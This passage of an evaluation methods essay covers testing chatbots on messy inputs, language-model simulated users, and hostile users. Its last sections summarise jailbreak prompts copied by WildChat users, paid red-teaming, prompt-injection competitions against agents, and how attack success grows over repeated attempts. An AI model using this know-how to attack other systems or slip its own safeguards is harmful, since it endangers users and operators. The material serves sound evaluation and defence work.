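Nobody seems to have repeated these alterations on 2026 models either. The closest test, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), covers six models from early 2026. The team rewrote 60 exam-style medical cases the way a patient might describe them, keeping every fact, and asked the models how urgently the patient needed care. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.7%.

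Even this small drop may have little to do with the wording. The exam-style prompts required a single-letter answer, while the patient-style ones allowed free text, which other models then converted to a letter. When the patient-style prompts also required a letter, accuracy was 84.4%, higher than for the exam style. So patient-style wording did not measurably reduce accuracy as long as the prompts included the facts.

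For recent models, missing or late facts seem to be a bigger problem than untidy wording. Small models may be an exception, since three in Laban's study kept only 86% to 92% of their score when the pieces came in one message. Speech is another exception, as callers to the Pittsburgh bus line found. A company with a limited budget for a typed chatbot should collect incomplete requests before worrying much about spelling.

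### Logs, rules and real errands

The parcel company's own log is the best source of careless inputs, because the errors are real and occur in their natural combinations. It is also the only one of the three sources that can show how common each kind of error is. A public log is a weaker guide, because the experienced users Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat may leave out fewer facts than the company's customers do.

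A log does not always show what the customer meant. Staff can sometimes find out from later messages or the delivery record, but a customer who typed "still nothing" and left may have been waiting for a parcel, a refund or a reply from the chatbot.

Altering clean inputs by rule is easy, and the evaluator knows exactly what changed. But rules produce only the problems their author thought of, so they are a poor source of strange inputs. They can also change more than intended. Lorenc, Marek and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmark of Public Intent Recognition Services*, imitated hesitant users of older chatbots by replacing a random word with a filler such as "uhm". If the rule replaces "airport" in a question about buses to the airport, it removes the destination, which the system needs. Inserting the filler between words would have tested hesitation alone.

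The third method is to have people pursue their own goals. The parcel company could recruit people who are waiting for a delivery and ask them to use the chatbot on their own phones the next time they have a question about it. They would have to find the tracking number themselves. The company should pay them whether or not they succeed, let them give up, and leave out attention checks. If it can't find enough people with real deliveries, it could post parcels to testers and delay some of the deliveries.

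This is slow and expensive, and the participants have still agreed to be studied. But it can show when people give up, and the company can ask them afterwards what they meant. Rules can't provide either kind of information, and logs seldom record what people meant.

### Why random typing errors look wrong

Gourabathina and colleagues inserted or replaced letters at a randomly chosen 3% of positions, which turned "past few days" into "pastV feWw days". People rarely type a stray capital in the middle of a word. They hit a neighbouring key, swap two letters, spell a word as it sounds or accept a wrong correction from their phone. A wrong correction often produces a correctly spelled word that means something else, which random letters almost never do.

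Random errors are also spread too evenly. If each letter had a 3% chance of being wrong, about 95% of 100-letter messages would contain at least one error. In real traffic, many messages have none and a few are barely readable.

The company can set more realistic rates by having staff mark the errors in a random sample from its log by hand, since a spelling checker flags street names and misses "form" typed for "from". Suppose a sample of 500 messages contains 400 errors, and 350 messages have none, 100 have one or two, and 50 have three or more. Scattering the 400 errors at random would leave only about 225 messages without errors and put three or more in about 24. The average number of errors per message would be right, but the set would have less than half as many very messy messages as the real sample.

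One solution is to copy errors in groups. The evaluator picks a real message at random, notes its errors, and makes the same kinds of error in a clean message of similar length. If the real message has no errors, the evaluator leaves the clean one unchanged.

Errors and missing facts may also be correlated. Suppose 30% of messages have spelling errors and 8% lack a tracking number. If the two were unrelated, 2.4% of messages would have both problems. But if the tracking number is missing from 15% of the misspelled messages and 5% of the others, 4.5% have both. The company should therefore also count how many messages in its log have each combination of problems.

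For a telephone service, altering text is a poor substitute for recording callers in their usual surroundings and running the audio through the company's own speech recogniser. Lorenc and colleagues left speech-recognition errors out of their test.

### Pairing messy inputs with clean ones

Messy inputs may also contain harder questions, so a lower score on them does not prove that the mess caused the drop. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real conversations that began with patients' questions, has this problem. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their second. The length of the conversation may have lowered the score, but second questions may also be harder.

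The solution is to test the same request in several versions. With four, the company can separate wording from missing facts:

| | With tracking number | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tidy** | "Where is my package? It's been a week. The number is 40718." | "Where is my package? It's been a week." |
| **Messy** | "wheres my pakage its been a week 40718" | "wheres my pakage its been a week" |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of wording, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the missing number. In the right-hand column, the tester supplies the number only if the chatbot asks. Hua and colleagues did something similar in extra runs, because their fixed scripts revealed the important facts whether or not the model asked for them.

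Tidying a real messy message is usually better than adding errors to a tidy one. Someone who hasn't seen the chatbot's answers should check that both versions of each message mean the same thing. A doctor who checked the 60 rewrites for Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that eight had changed the content or the urgency, and the team replaced them.

To analyse the results, let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the chatbot succeeds only on the clean version, and *c* the number in which it succeeds only on the messy one. Then:

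cost of the mess = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Suppose that in 500 pairs the chatbot succeeds only on the clean version 40 times and only on the messy version 15 times. Messiness lowers the success rate by 25 / 500, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the company had instead compared 500 clean inputs with 500 unrelated messy ones, and the success rates were 90% and 85%, the standard error would have been 2.1 points. The company would have needed about 1,000 of each to match the precision of the paired test.

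The chatbot's results differed in 55 of the 500 pairs, or 11%, but some of these would have differed even without the mess, if the company had just run the clean version twice. Li and colleagues found such variation even with the models' randomness set to its minimum. When they repeated 60 of their experiments that had shown large effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Random changes go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out in *b* − *c*, but they inflate the count of changed results. The company should run the clean inputs twice before it reports that count.

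### Scoring inputs with no single right answer

Inputs like these can be scored, although some people object that they don't belong in an evaluation set because they have no correct answer. If a user asks "Where is my package?" without giving a tracking number, a good reply asks for the number, and a scoring rule can give credit for that.

A clarifying question is useful if the answer would change what the chatbot should do, the customer is likely to know it, and it isn't already in the conversation. The company could score each conversation as follows:

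| What the input needs | What the chatbot does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | Asks for it, then resolves the request | 1 |
| A missing fact | Asks for it, then gets the request wrong | 0.5 |
| A missing fact | Guesses, or asks for something else | 0 |
| Only an answer | Answers correctly at once | 1 |
| Only an answer | Asks an unnecessary question, then answers correctly | 0.5 |
| Only an answer | Answers wrongly | 0 |
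| No action yet, as with a greeting | Offers help or points out a likely mistake | 1 |
| No action yet, as with a greeting | Invents a request or acts on one | 0 |

Any action that could do harm before the chatbot has the missing fact, such as cancelling the wrong delivery, should score 0 whatever follows.

The rule should consider which questions a reply asks, not just how many. In Hua's experiment, 8 of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, but the replies to the vomiting patient did not ask about illness and medicines. The rule also has to cover later replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers to their four emergency cases made the advice depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. A test with one message and one reply cannot show whether such advice would have led to the right care.

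The half points are a matter of judgement, so the company should publish how often each outcome occurred. It should also report results for incomplete requests separately. If 8% of messages lack a necessary fact, a chatbot that never asks for missing facts could still score 92% overall.

Even careful graders will disagree about what a good reply to some inputs would be. One remedy is to accept more than one answer. Of the 60 medical cases, 24 allowed either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. If graders still can't agree, the company should mark the input as unscorable and keep it in the report.

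Suppose 60 of 600 careless and strange inputs are unscorable, and the chatbot handles 459 of the other 540 well. Deleting the 60 gives a success rate of 85%. Counting them all as failures gives 76.5%, and counting them all as successes gives 86.5%. The company should report the 85% with this range and say why the 60 had no score.

Technical failures need a separate count. Li and colleagues treated requests that never finished as missing data rather than wrong answers, which is sensible in a study of how models use earlier replies. But the parcel company should count them as failures, because a customer who never gets a reply has not been helped.

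## Using language models as difficult users

Testing a chatbot on incomplete requests requires a user who can reply. If a customer leaves out the tracking number and the chatbot asks for it, someone has to supply it. A replayed log can't do this, because the customer in the log was talking to a different chatbot. The parcel company could pay people to answer, but it would need them again for every new version. Many developers therefore use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the user in a test conversation. Simulated users are cheap and can be told to be rude or vague, though not necessarily in the way customers are.

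### How a simulated user works

A typical test has five steps:

1. The simulator receives a goal, the facts the customer would know and sometimes a persona, such as an impatient person who writes in fragments.
2. It writes the opening message.
3. The agent (here, a chatbot that can look up and change records) replies.
4. The two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
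5. A program compares the final records with the correct ones. If the customer wanted a parcel redirected, the new address should be there.

This setup can bring back the bias it is meant to remove. The simulator is usually a model that its developer trained to be clear, patient and helpful. Like a crowdworker, it gets the relevant facts in its instructions. It also has no reason to give up. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated user ends the conversation only once it has achieved its goal. Telling a simulator to be difficult adds only the difficulties that the developer thought of and the model can imitate.

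### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University replaced the simulated user in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 people on Prolific to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Three people did each task, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

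The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. With 495 human conversations, the 95% range for the human figure is roughly 59% to 68%, so chance does not explain the gap between people and the easiest simulator. But that gap is the largest of many, and the agent's success rate with a typical simulator was closer to its rate with people.

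The simulators also wrote differently from people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in a full sentence and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

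Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with paid role-players who had assigned goals, not with real customers. The team kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the part with reasonable effort. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six that a researcher would have kept. A filter like this probably removes careless people. Recruited callers to the Pittsburgh bus line succeeded more often than the public did, so the gap between simulators and real customers may be larger than the one in this study.

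The success rates also depend on τ-bench's automatic check. Among conversations that failed the check, participants considered 70.6% successful, and among those that passed, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. People can be wrong, for example if they don't notice that the agent refunded the wrong item. Still, 63.6% is the rate at which the agent produced one specified result, not the share of satisfied customers.

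### The similarity index

The Carnegie Mellon team combined its comparisons into an index from 0 to 100, which is the unweighted average of six scores. The table gives GPT-4o's scores. The last column shows how closely groups of participants matched one another, which is a realistic ceiling for the model.

| Part | What it compares | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 31.5 | 87.4 |
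| Information pattern | How much users reveal, and how early | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions, pushback | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 72.4 | 93.5 |
| Outcome calibration | Agent's success on tasks of similar difficulty | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Evaluation | Ratings of the agent after the conversation | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | | **71.2** | **92.7** |

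Each of the first four parts averages several features. If *M* is the simulator's value for a feature and *H* is the human value, then:

feature score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

This formula gives GPT-4o a score of about 48 for politeness and about 7 for its share of short turns. For outcome calibration, the team sorted tasks into five difficulty levels, took the gap between simulated and human success rates at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks. GPT-4o's average gap was 9.6 percentage points, which gives a score of 90.4.

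The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, but a high index does not guarantee realistic success rates. GPT-5.1 had the fourth-highest index, 73.5, and an average gap of 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index, 60.3, but its gap was only 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. An evaluator who wants to predict success should therefore check outcome calibration separately, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

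The first four parts also compare only averages. People were polite in about 15% of their turns, and a simulator could match that by being polite in every turn of 15% of its conversations and never in the rest.

### Participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the parcel company could not correct its score by subtracting a fixed amount, as it could if simulators only made tests easier. The researchers recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

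Part of the problem is that results depend on which model simulates the user. When the team ran all 115 retail tasks with four simulators, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The direction of the error also varied with difficulty. On moderately difficult tasks, the agent succeeded with 60% of simulated users but only 39.0% of American participants. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded with 30.8% of participants.

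The result for the hardest tasks probably overstates the simulator's error. Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty by running the simulator five times per task, so the hardest tasks were those with five failures. Some of those failures would have been bad luck, so another five runs with the simulator might have gone better. When the team reran it with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Bad luck can't easily explain the result for moderate tasks, although there were only three of them.

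The match also depended on who the participants were. The table covers American participants of all ages. The calibration gap is the average difference between simulated and human success across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 50.0% | |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

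The simulator's average success for speakers of Standard American English was almost exactly right, but only because its errors on easier and harder tasks cancelled out. It overstated success for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) by more than ten points. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration gap was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and AAVE speakers.

Conversations with simulators also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40.0%. For the human failures, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. People misunderstood the task or followed only part of it, much as participants in the medical trial left out facts that the model needed. A company that relied on simulated failures might spend its time improving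 how the agent carries out clear requests, even though its customers mostly needed help making themselves understood.

### Users who leave or argue

Chen studied real customers who, unlike role-players, were deciding whether they wanted what they asked for. The data were 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and 793 of them ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the start of a conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the one the customer had written.

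Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The customer seemed to be considering a purchase in 40.1% of the simulated messages, but in only 21.9% of the real ones. For example, where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulator generated "How much?"

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. On a five-stage scale of interest, its average error fell from 0.24 stages too keen to almost zero. But it was still slightly too keen compared with people who never paid, and now too reluctant compared with those who did. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

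That conclusion is too strong. The simulator saw only the earlier messages, and a reply such as "Busy" is a clue that the customer won't buy. So even a simulator that gave each reply exactly as often as real customers with the same history would seem too keen when compared with customers who later didn't buy, and too reluctant when compared with those who did. The instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks, at least for single messages in this one service.

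Recent models can also be too argumentative. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The table shows how often the next message disputed the chatbot's reply or insisted on the user's position.

| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
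| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, and language models assigned all the labels. Even so, four of the five simulators clearly pushed back more than people did.

GPT-6 Luna's pushback also depended more than real users' on whether the chatbot was wrong. When the chatbot challenged it, Luna pushed back 48.8% of the time if the chatbot was wrong and 21.1% if the chatbot was right, compared with 23.8% and 19.3% for real users. In some conversations, Luna corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A parcel company that tested its chatbot with Luna would therefore learn little about customers who insist that a parcel never came when a neighbour has it. Showing Luna examples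 of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still did not react differently to challenges and endorsements.

### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

Giving the model a more detailed persona did not help when the Carnegie Mellon team tried it. The team told GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

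| Feature | People | Default simulator | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that came in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns that changed approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The persona improved the first two features and made the others worse. One small experiment can't rule out that another prompt would work, but Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Asking their simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration gap for Indian participants by 6.2 points but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

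*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also automates the search for personas, by repeatedly rewriting a program that generates them and keeping versions whose conversations resemble real ones. Human judges took the simulated users for people 80.4% of the time. But Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that these personas made simulated success rates less accurate. They used 483 of the human conversations from Carnegie Mellon, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulator, the simulated success rate was off by 9 points without a persona and by 22 with one of these personas. Their own method, which derives personas from real conversations, did about as well as no persona on GPT-5.4 Mini and better on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

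Such personas may still be useful for training. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, agents trained with them did better with live users. Practice with varied users can help an agent even if the simulated success rate is wrong.

Another approach is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that one such model, UserLM, substantially lowers assistants' measured performance. A lower score doesn't show that the simulated users are more realistic, though. The Carnegie Mellon study tested an agent with UserLM and three other models fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like people. The agent did worse with all four than with people, but the researchers blame the simulators' failure to follow instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. These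 results come mostly from small models, and a larger one trained on conversations with a company's own customers might do better.

Other researchers build the difficult behaviour into the test software. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who ask for unavailable services, go off on tangents, lose patience or send incomplete messages. The software cuts some messages off partway and makes anger more likely with each delay or failure. It also tracks which facts the user has given and makes sure the user gives the rest before the conversation ends. The table shows agents' success rates on 89 booking tasks.

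| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini performed well with each behaviour alone, but its success fell to 76.1% when users combined tangents with incomplete messages. Agents also failed by apologising much more to angry users, which used up their limited number of steps and could make the users angrier.

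The simulated users eventually provide every fact, so missing information can't explain the lower scores. But this also makes them more cooperative than a customer who leaves without ever finding the tracking number. Nine people judged their realism and preferred them to a simulator with only a written persona about 70% of the time. Nobody compared them with real difficult customers, so the scores are stress-test results rather than estimates of performance with those customers.

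More recent tests have tried to make difficult users more realistic. *CRAB-Bench* (2026) bases its personas on the Carnegie Mellon study's categories and instructs the simulator not to apologise for the agent's mistakes or help it recover. *UserSWE* (2026), a test for coding agents, includes users who describe a problem vaguely or suggest the wrong cause. The behaviour of each persona is invented, but its frequency is based on real sessions, which makes the mix of users more realistic.

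### Checking a simulator against people

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The parcel company could do this as follows:

1. Write down the claim and the largest error it can tolerate.
2. Draw tasks at random from every stratum, including easy and hard ones. Use earlier runs to judge difficulty, so that luck in the new runs doesn't affect the sorting.
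3. Have real customers do the tasks if possible, and keep the conversations of those who are careless or give up.
4. Test at least two chatbots with the same people and simulators.
5. Compare success in each stratum, the order of the chatbots, when users leave and who caused the failures.
6. After any change to the simulator, check it again with different people and tasks.

The number of human conversations limits how small a gap the check can detect. With 200 conversations and a success rate of 64%, the 95% margin of error is about 6.7 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a 14-point gap, but the company could easily miss a 5-point gap.

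The company can also use the human sample to correct the simulated score. Suppose the chatbot succeeds with simulated users on 78% of 1,000 tasks. People also try a random 200 of these tasks, and on those the chatbot succeeds with 76% of simulated users and 64% of people. The estimate for people on all 1,000 tasks is 64 + (78 − 76), or 66%. The same correction is used to combine AI labels with a small human sample, and it works only if the 200 people resemble the customers.

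The check may miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, spoiled a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work or favour one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults. The behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon index was little better than guessing at separating spoiled conversations from normal ones. The team's own measures detected all ten faults, but the team designed them after seeing what the others had missed. The parcel company can run a similar test by telling its simulator to accept wrong delivery dates and seeing whether the check detects the fault.

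What the company needs from the check depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can fail in this way | One failed conversation in which the user's messages are plausible |
| The new chatbot handles impatient customers better than the old one | The same order with impatient people, by more than chance would explain |
| The chatbot will solve 66% of requests | A close match with real customers in each stratum, or a correction based on them |
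| The chatbot works equally well for speakers of a certain dialect | Results from people who speak it |
| Customers will accept a justified refusal | Real customers' reactions to justified and unjustified refusals |

Simulated attackers are an exception, because an attack that works is a problem whether or not it resembles anything a customer has written.

A successful check applies only to the simulator the company tested. If the company replaces the model behind the simulator, the chatbot's score may change even though the chatbot has not. The score differed by nearly nine points between simulators running two versions of Claude Sonnet.

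## Sampling hostile users

A simulated attacker can show that an attack on the parcel company's chatbot works, but not how many customers will try it or how far a determined person would get. Real hostile users are also harder to sample than careless ones, because they change their behaviour when the chatbot changes.

In April and May 2023, a larger share of chatbot replies than of user messages in WildChat was toxic. Toxic replies then became much rarer, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. An attack success rate measured in May would therefore have been a poor forecast for July. Such an improvement may not last, because attackers adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily beat systems with a reported attack success rate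 of zero.

### Prevalence and success under a budget

The company can still estimate how common hostile inputs are in its current traffic from a random or weighted sample of its log. It can also use a stress test to measure how often a specified kind of attacker achieves a specified result within a set time and number of attempts.

These two numbers can change independently. If a new filter makes casual troublemakers give up, prevalence might fall from 1.2% to 0.6% while skilled attackers learn how the filter works and succeed as often as before. If a working attack spreads on social media, prevalence might triple even though the chatbot is no weaker.

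Multiplying the two does not give the rate of successful attacks either, because most of the hostile customers in the log are less skilled than hired attackers, and one trial by a hired attacker may include 20 attempts.

### Copied prompts in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues counted uses of the seven attack prompts that WildChat's users most often copied from the internet. They treated an attack as successful if either of their two toxicity classifiers flagged the chatbot's response.

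| Prompt | Times sent | Users | Times per user | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| 2 | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| 3 | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.9% |
| 5 | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.8% |
| 6 | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.4% |
| 7 | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.2% |

The first prompt appears in the most messages, but two and a half times as many people used the second. A random sample of 100 of these 9,845 messages would include about 40 copies of the first prompt, so it would mostly test whether the chatbot resists a few well-known prompts.

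Copies also affect the success rate. Weighting each prompt by its number of messages gives an average success rate of 52%, while weighting by its number of users gives about 44%, because the most widely used prompt worked least often. (The second figure assumes that each prompt worked equally well for everyone who sent it.)

The evaluator can group copies by ignoring differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation, then putting messages that share a long passage into the same family. Comparing only the opening characters, as Hicke and Tomlinson did to find templates, would miss a copy with a new first line. Someone should read a few messages from each family, since people can use the same text to ask for very different things. The evaluator then records how many messages and users each family has, and when it first appeared.

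How to treat copies depends on the claim. An estimate of prevalence should include every copy, because people sent them all, but its margin of error should allow for users who sent many. A stress test needs only one or two versions from each family. If the developer uses some of the attacks to improve the chatbot, each family should go entirely to the developer or entirely into the test. Otherwise the chatbot may pass because it has already seen nearly the same text.

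Removing exact duplicates is not enough. Dziemian and colleagues removed them from their competition data and still found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant.

Logs record people who want something from the system, even if only amusement. They miss attackers who refuse consent or use a route the logs don't cover, and a careful fraudster may go unrecognised.

### Paid attackers

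A company that needs more attacks than its log contains can pay people to make them. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a chatbot while trying to provoke it into saying something offensive. The workers produced 5,784 conversations with several chatbots, and 79% of the conversations contained at least one offensive message from the chatbot.

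Xu and colleagues warn against using these live results to compare chatbots, because the workers' skill and experience changed during the project. Their figures support the warning. In the live results, one chatbot gave offensive replies 29.4% of the time and a modified version of it 40.1%. When the team gave both the same 180 conversations to continue, however, people judged 55.0% of the original's replies acceptable and 55.6% of the modified version's. The gap in the live results may have arisen because the workers who attacked the modified version were more practised.

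*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger project at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, where they paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. The workers made 38,961 attacks on randomly assigned models, without knowing which model they were attacking.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, around 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were consistently good at getting harmful replies, and others were consistently poor at it. Ganguli and colleagues found that the main comparisons between models still held after allowing for these differences in attack count and skill. An overall success rate would be less reliable, because it depends heavily on who those 50 workers were.

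Payment per task also affected what the workers sent. Some filled in one template again and again, which let them finish more tasks but added little new to the dataset.

The workers did not always agree on what counted as success. When three reviewers rated a sample of the attacks, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. An undeserved refund is easier to score, because the company can check whether it paid the money.

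Paid workers have time to spare and will follow instructions, even instructions to misbehave. Of the 115 who answered a survey for Ganguli and colleagues, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. The workers also never tried to get harmful computer code, and the researchers' coworkers found a successful type of attack that does not appear in the dataset.

### Open competitions

Attackers choose to enter public competitions, which pay for successful attacks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a competition in which people from more than 50 countries tried to make language models produce a harmless target phrase or reveal a hidden key. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in which people attacked AI agents in simulated jobs. Dziemian and colleagues describe a narrower competition,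 in which participants could attack only through material that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulhoff and colleagues | over 2,800 | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% | $37,500 |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 3.4% | $171,800 |
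| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | $40,000 |

The goals and rules differed, so the falling success rates don't show that models became safer. The rates also depend on which attempts the organisers count. The HackAPrompt figure covers the practice page, where people experimented. Of the 41,596 prompts that contestants formally submitted, 83.2% succeeded. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict. The success rate was 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions, but 3.2% across all attempts.

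Rewards affect which systems people attack. HackAPrompt doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate prize for attacks on Flan, a smaller model. GPT-3 was the default choice on the practice page but received only a tenth of the prompts there. Dziemian and colleagues reduced this imbalance by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant. Most models then had 130 to 160 attackers, though the number of attempts still varied.

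Competitions depend on a few enthusiasts as much as crowdwork does. In the competition with 464 participants, the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Organisers can recruit more widely, as in the NIST ARIA pilot in late 2024, which was open to any US resident and enrolled 457 people (*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). Wider recruitment brings in people with different knowledge and concerns, but probably few professional criminals.

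Someone who can steal $100,000 with an attack has little reason to reveal it for a share of a $40,000 prize. Other attackers may fear legal trouble or never hear about the competition. Willison (2026) discussed an open challenge in which about 6,000 attacks had failed, and pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. That many failed attempts are much weaker evidence of security if they come from people who share the same few ideas.

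### Why the average success rate is not enough

Attackers can usually try again, so an evaluator may want to calculate the chance of success over many attempts from the success rate of a single attempt. The result will be wrong if some of the things attackers want, such as a refund or another customer's address, are harder to get than others.

Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds against a given target. If the tries are independent:

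success within *k* tries = average over all targets of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The evaluator has to do the calculation for each target and then average the results. Averaging the success rate per try, *p*, first gives a result that is too high whenever *p* varies and there is more than one try. The table shows three sets of targets, each with an average *p* of 5%.

| Tries | Every target fails on 5% of tries | Half never fail, half fail on 10% of tries | One in 20 always fails, the rest never do |
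|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success against every target, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some targets were much harder than others or because repeated attempts tended to fail for the same reason.

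Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two automated methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini. One was less successful with a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. With only one attempt per target, the wrong method would have appeared more dangerous.

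Feng and colleagues also try to predict success with a large budget from a smaller test. They assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If *S* is the success rate measured after *n* tries, their forecast for *N* tries is:

forecast = 1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n* / *N*)^*α*

The number *α* (alpha) comes from fitting the curve to the test results. It is small when many targets are nearly immune, so success rises slowly. For example, if 40% of targets have failed after 100 tries and *α* is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 70%. In the team's tests, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

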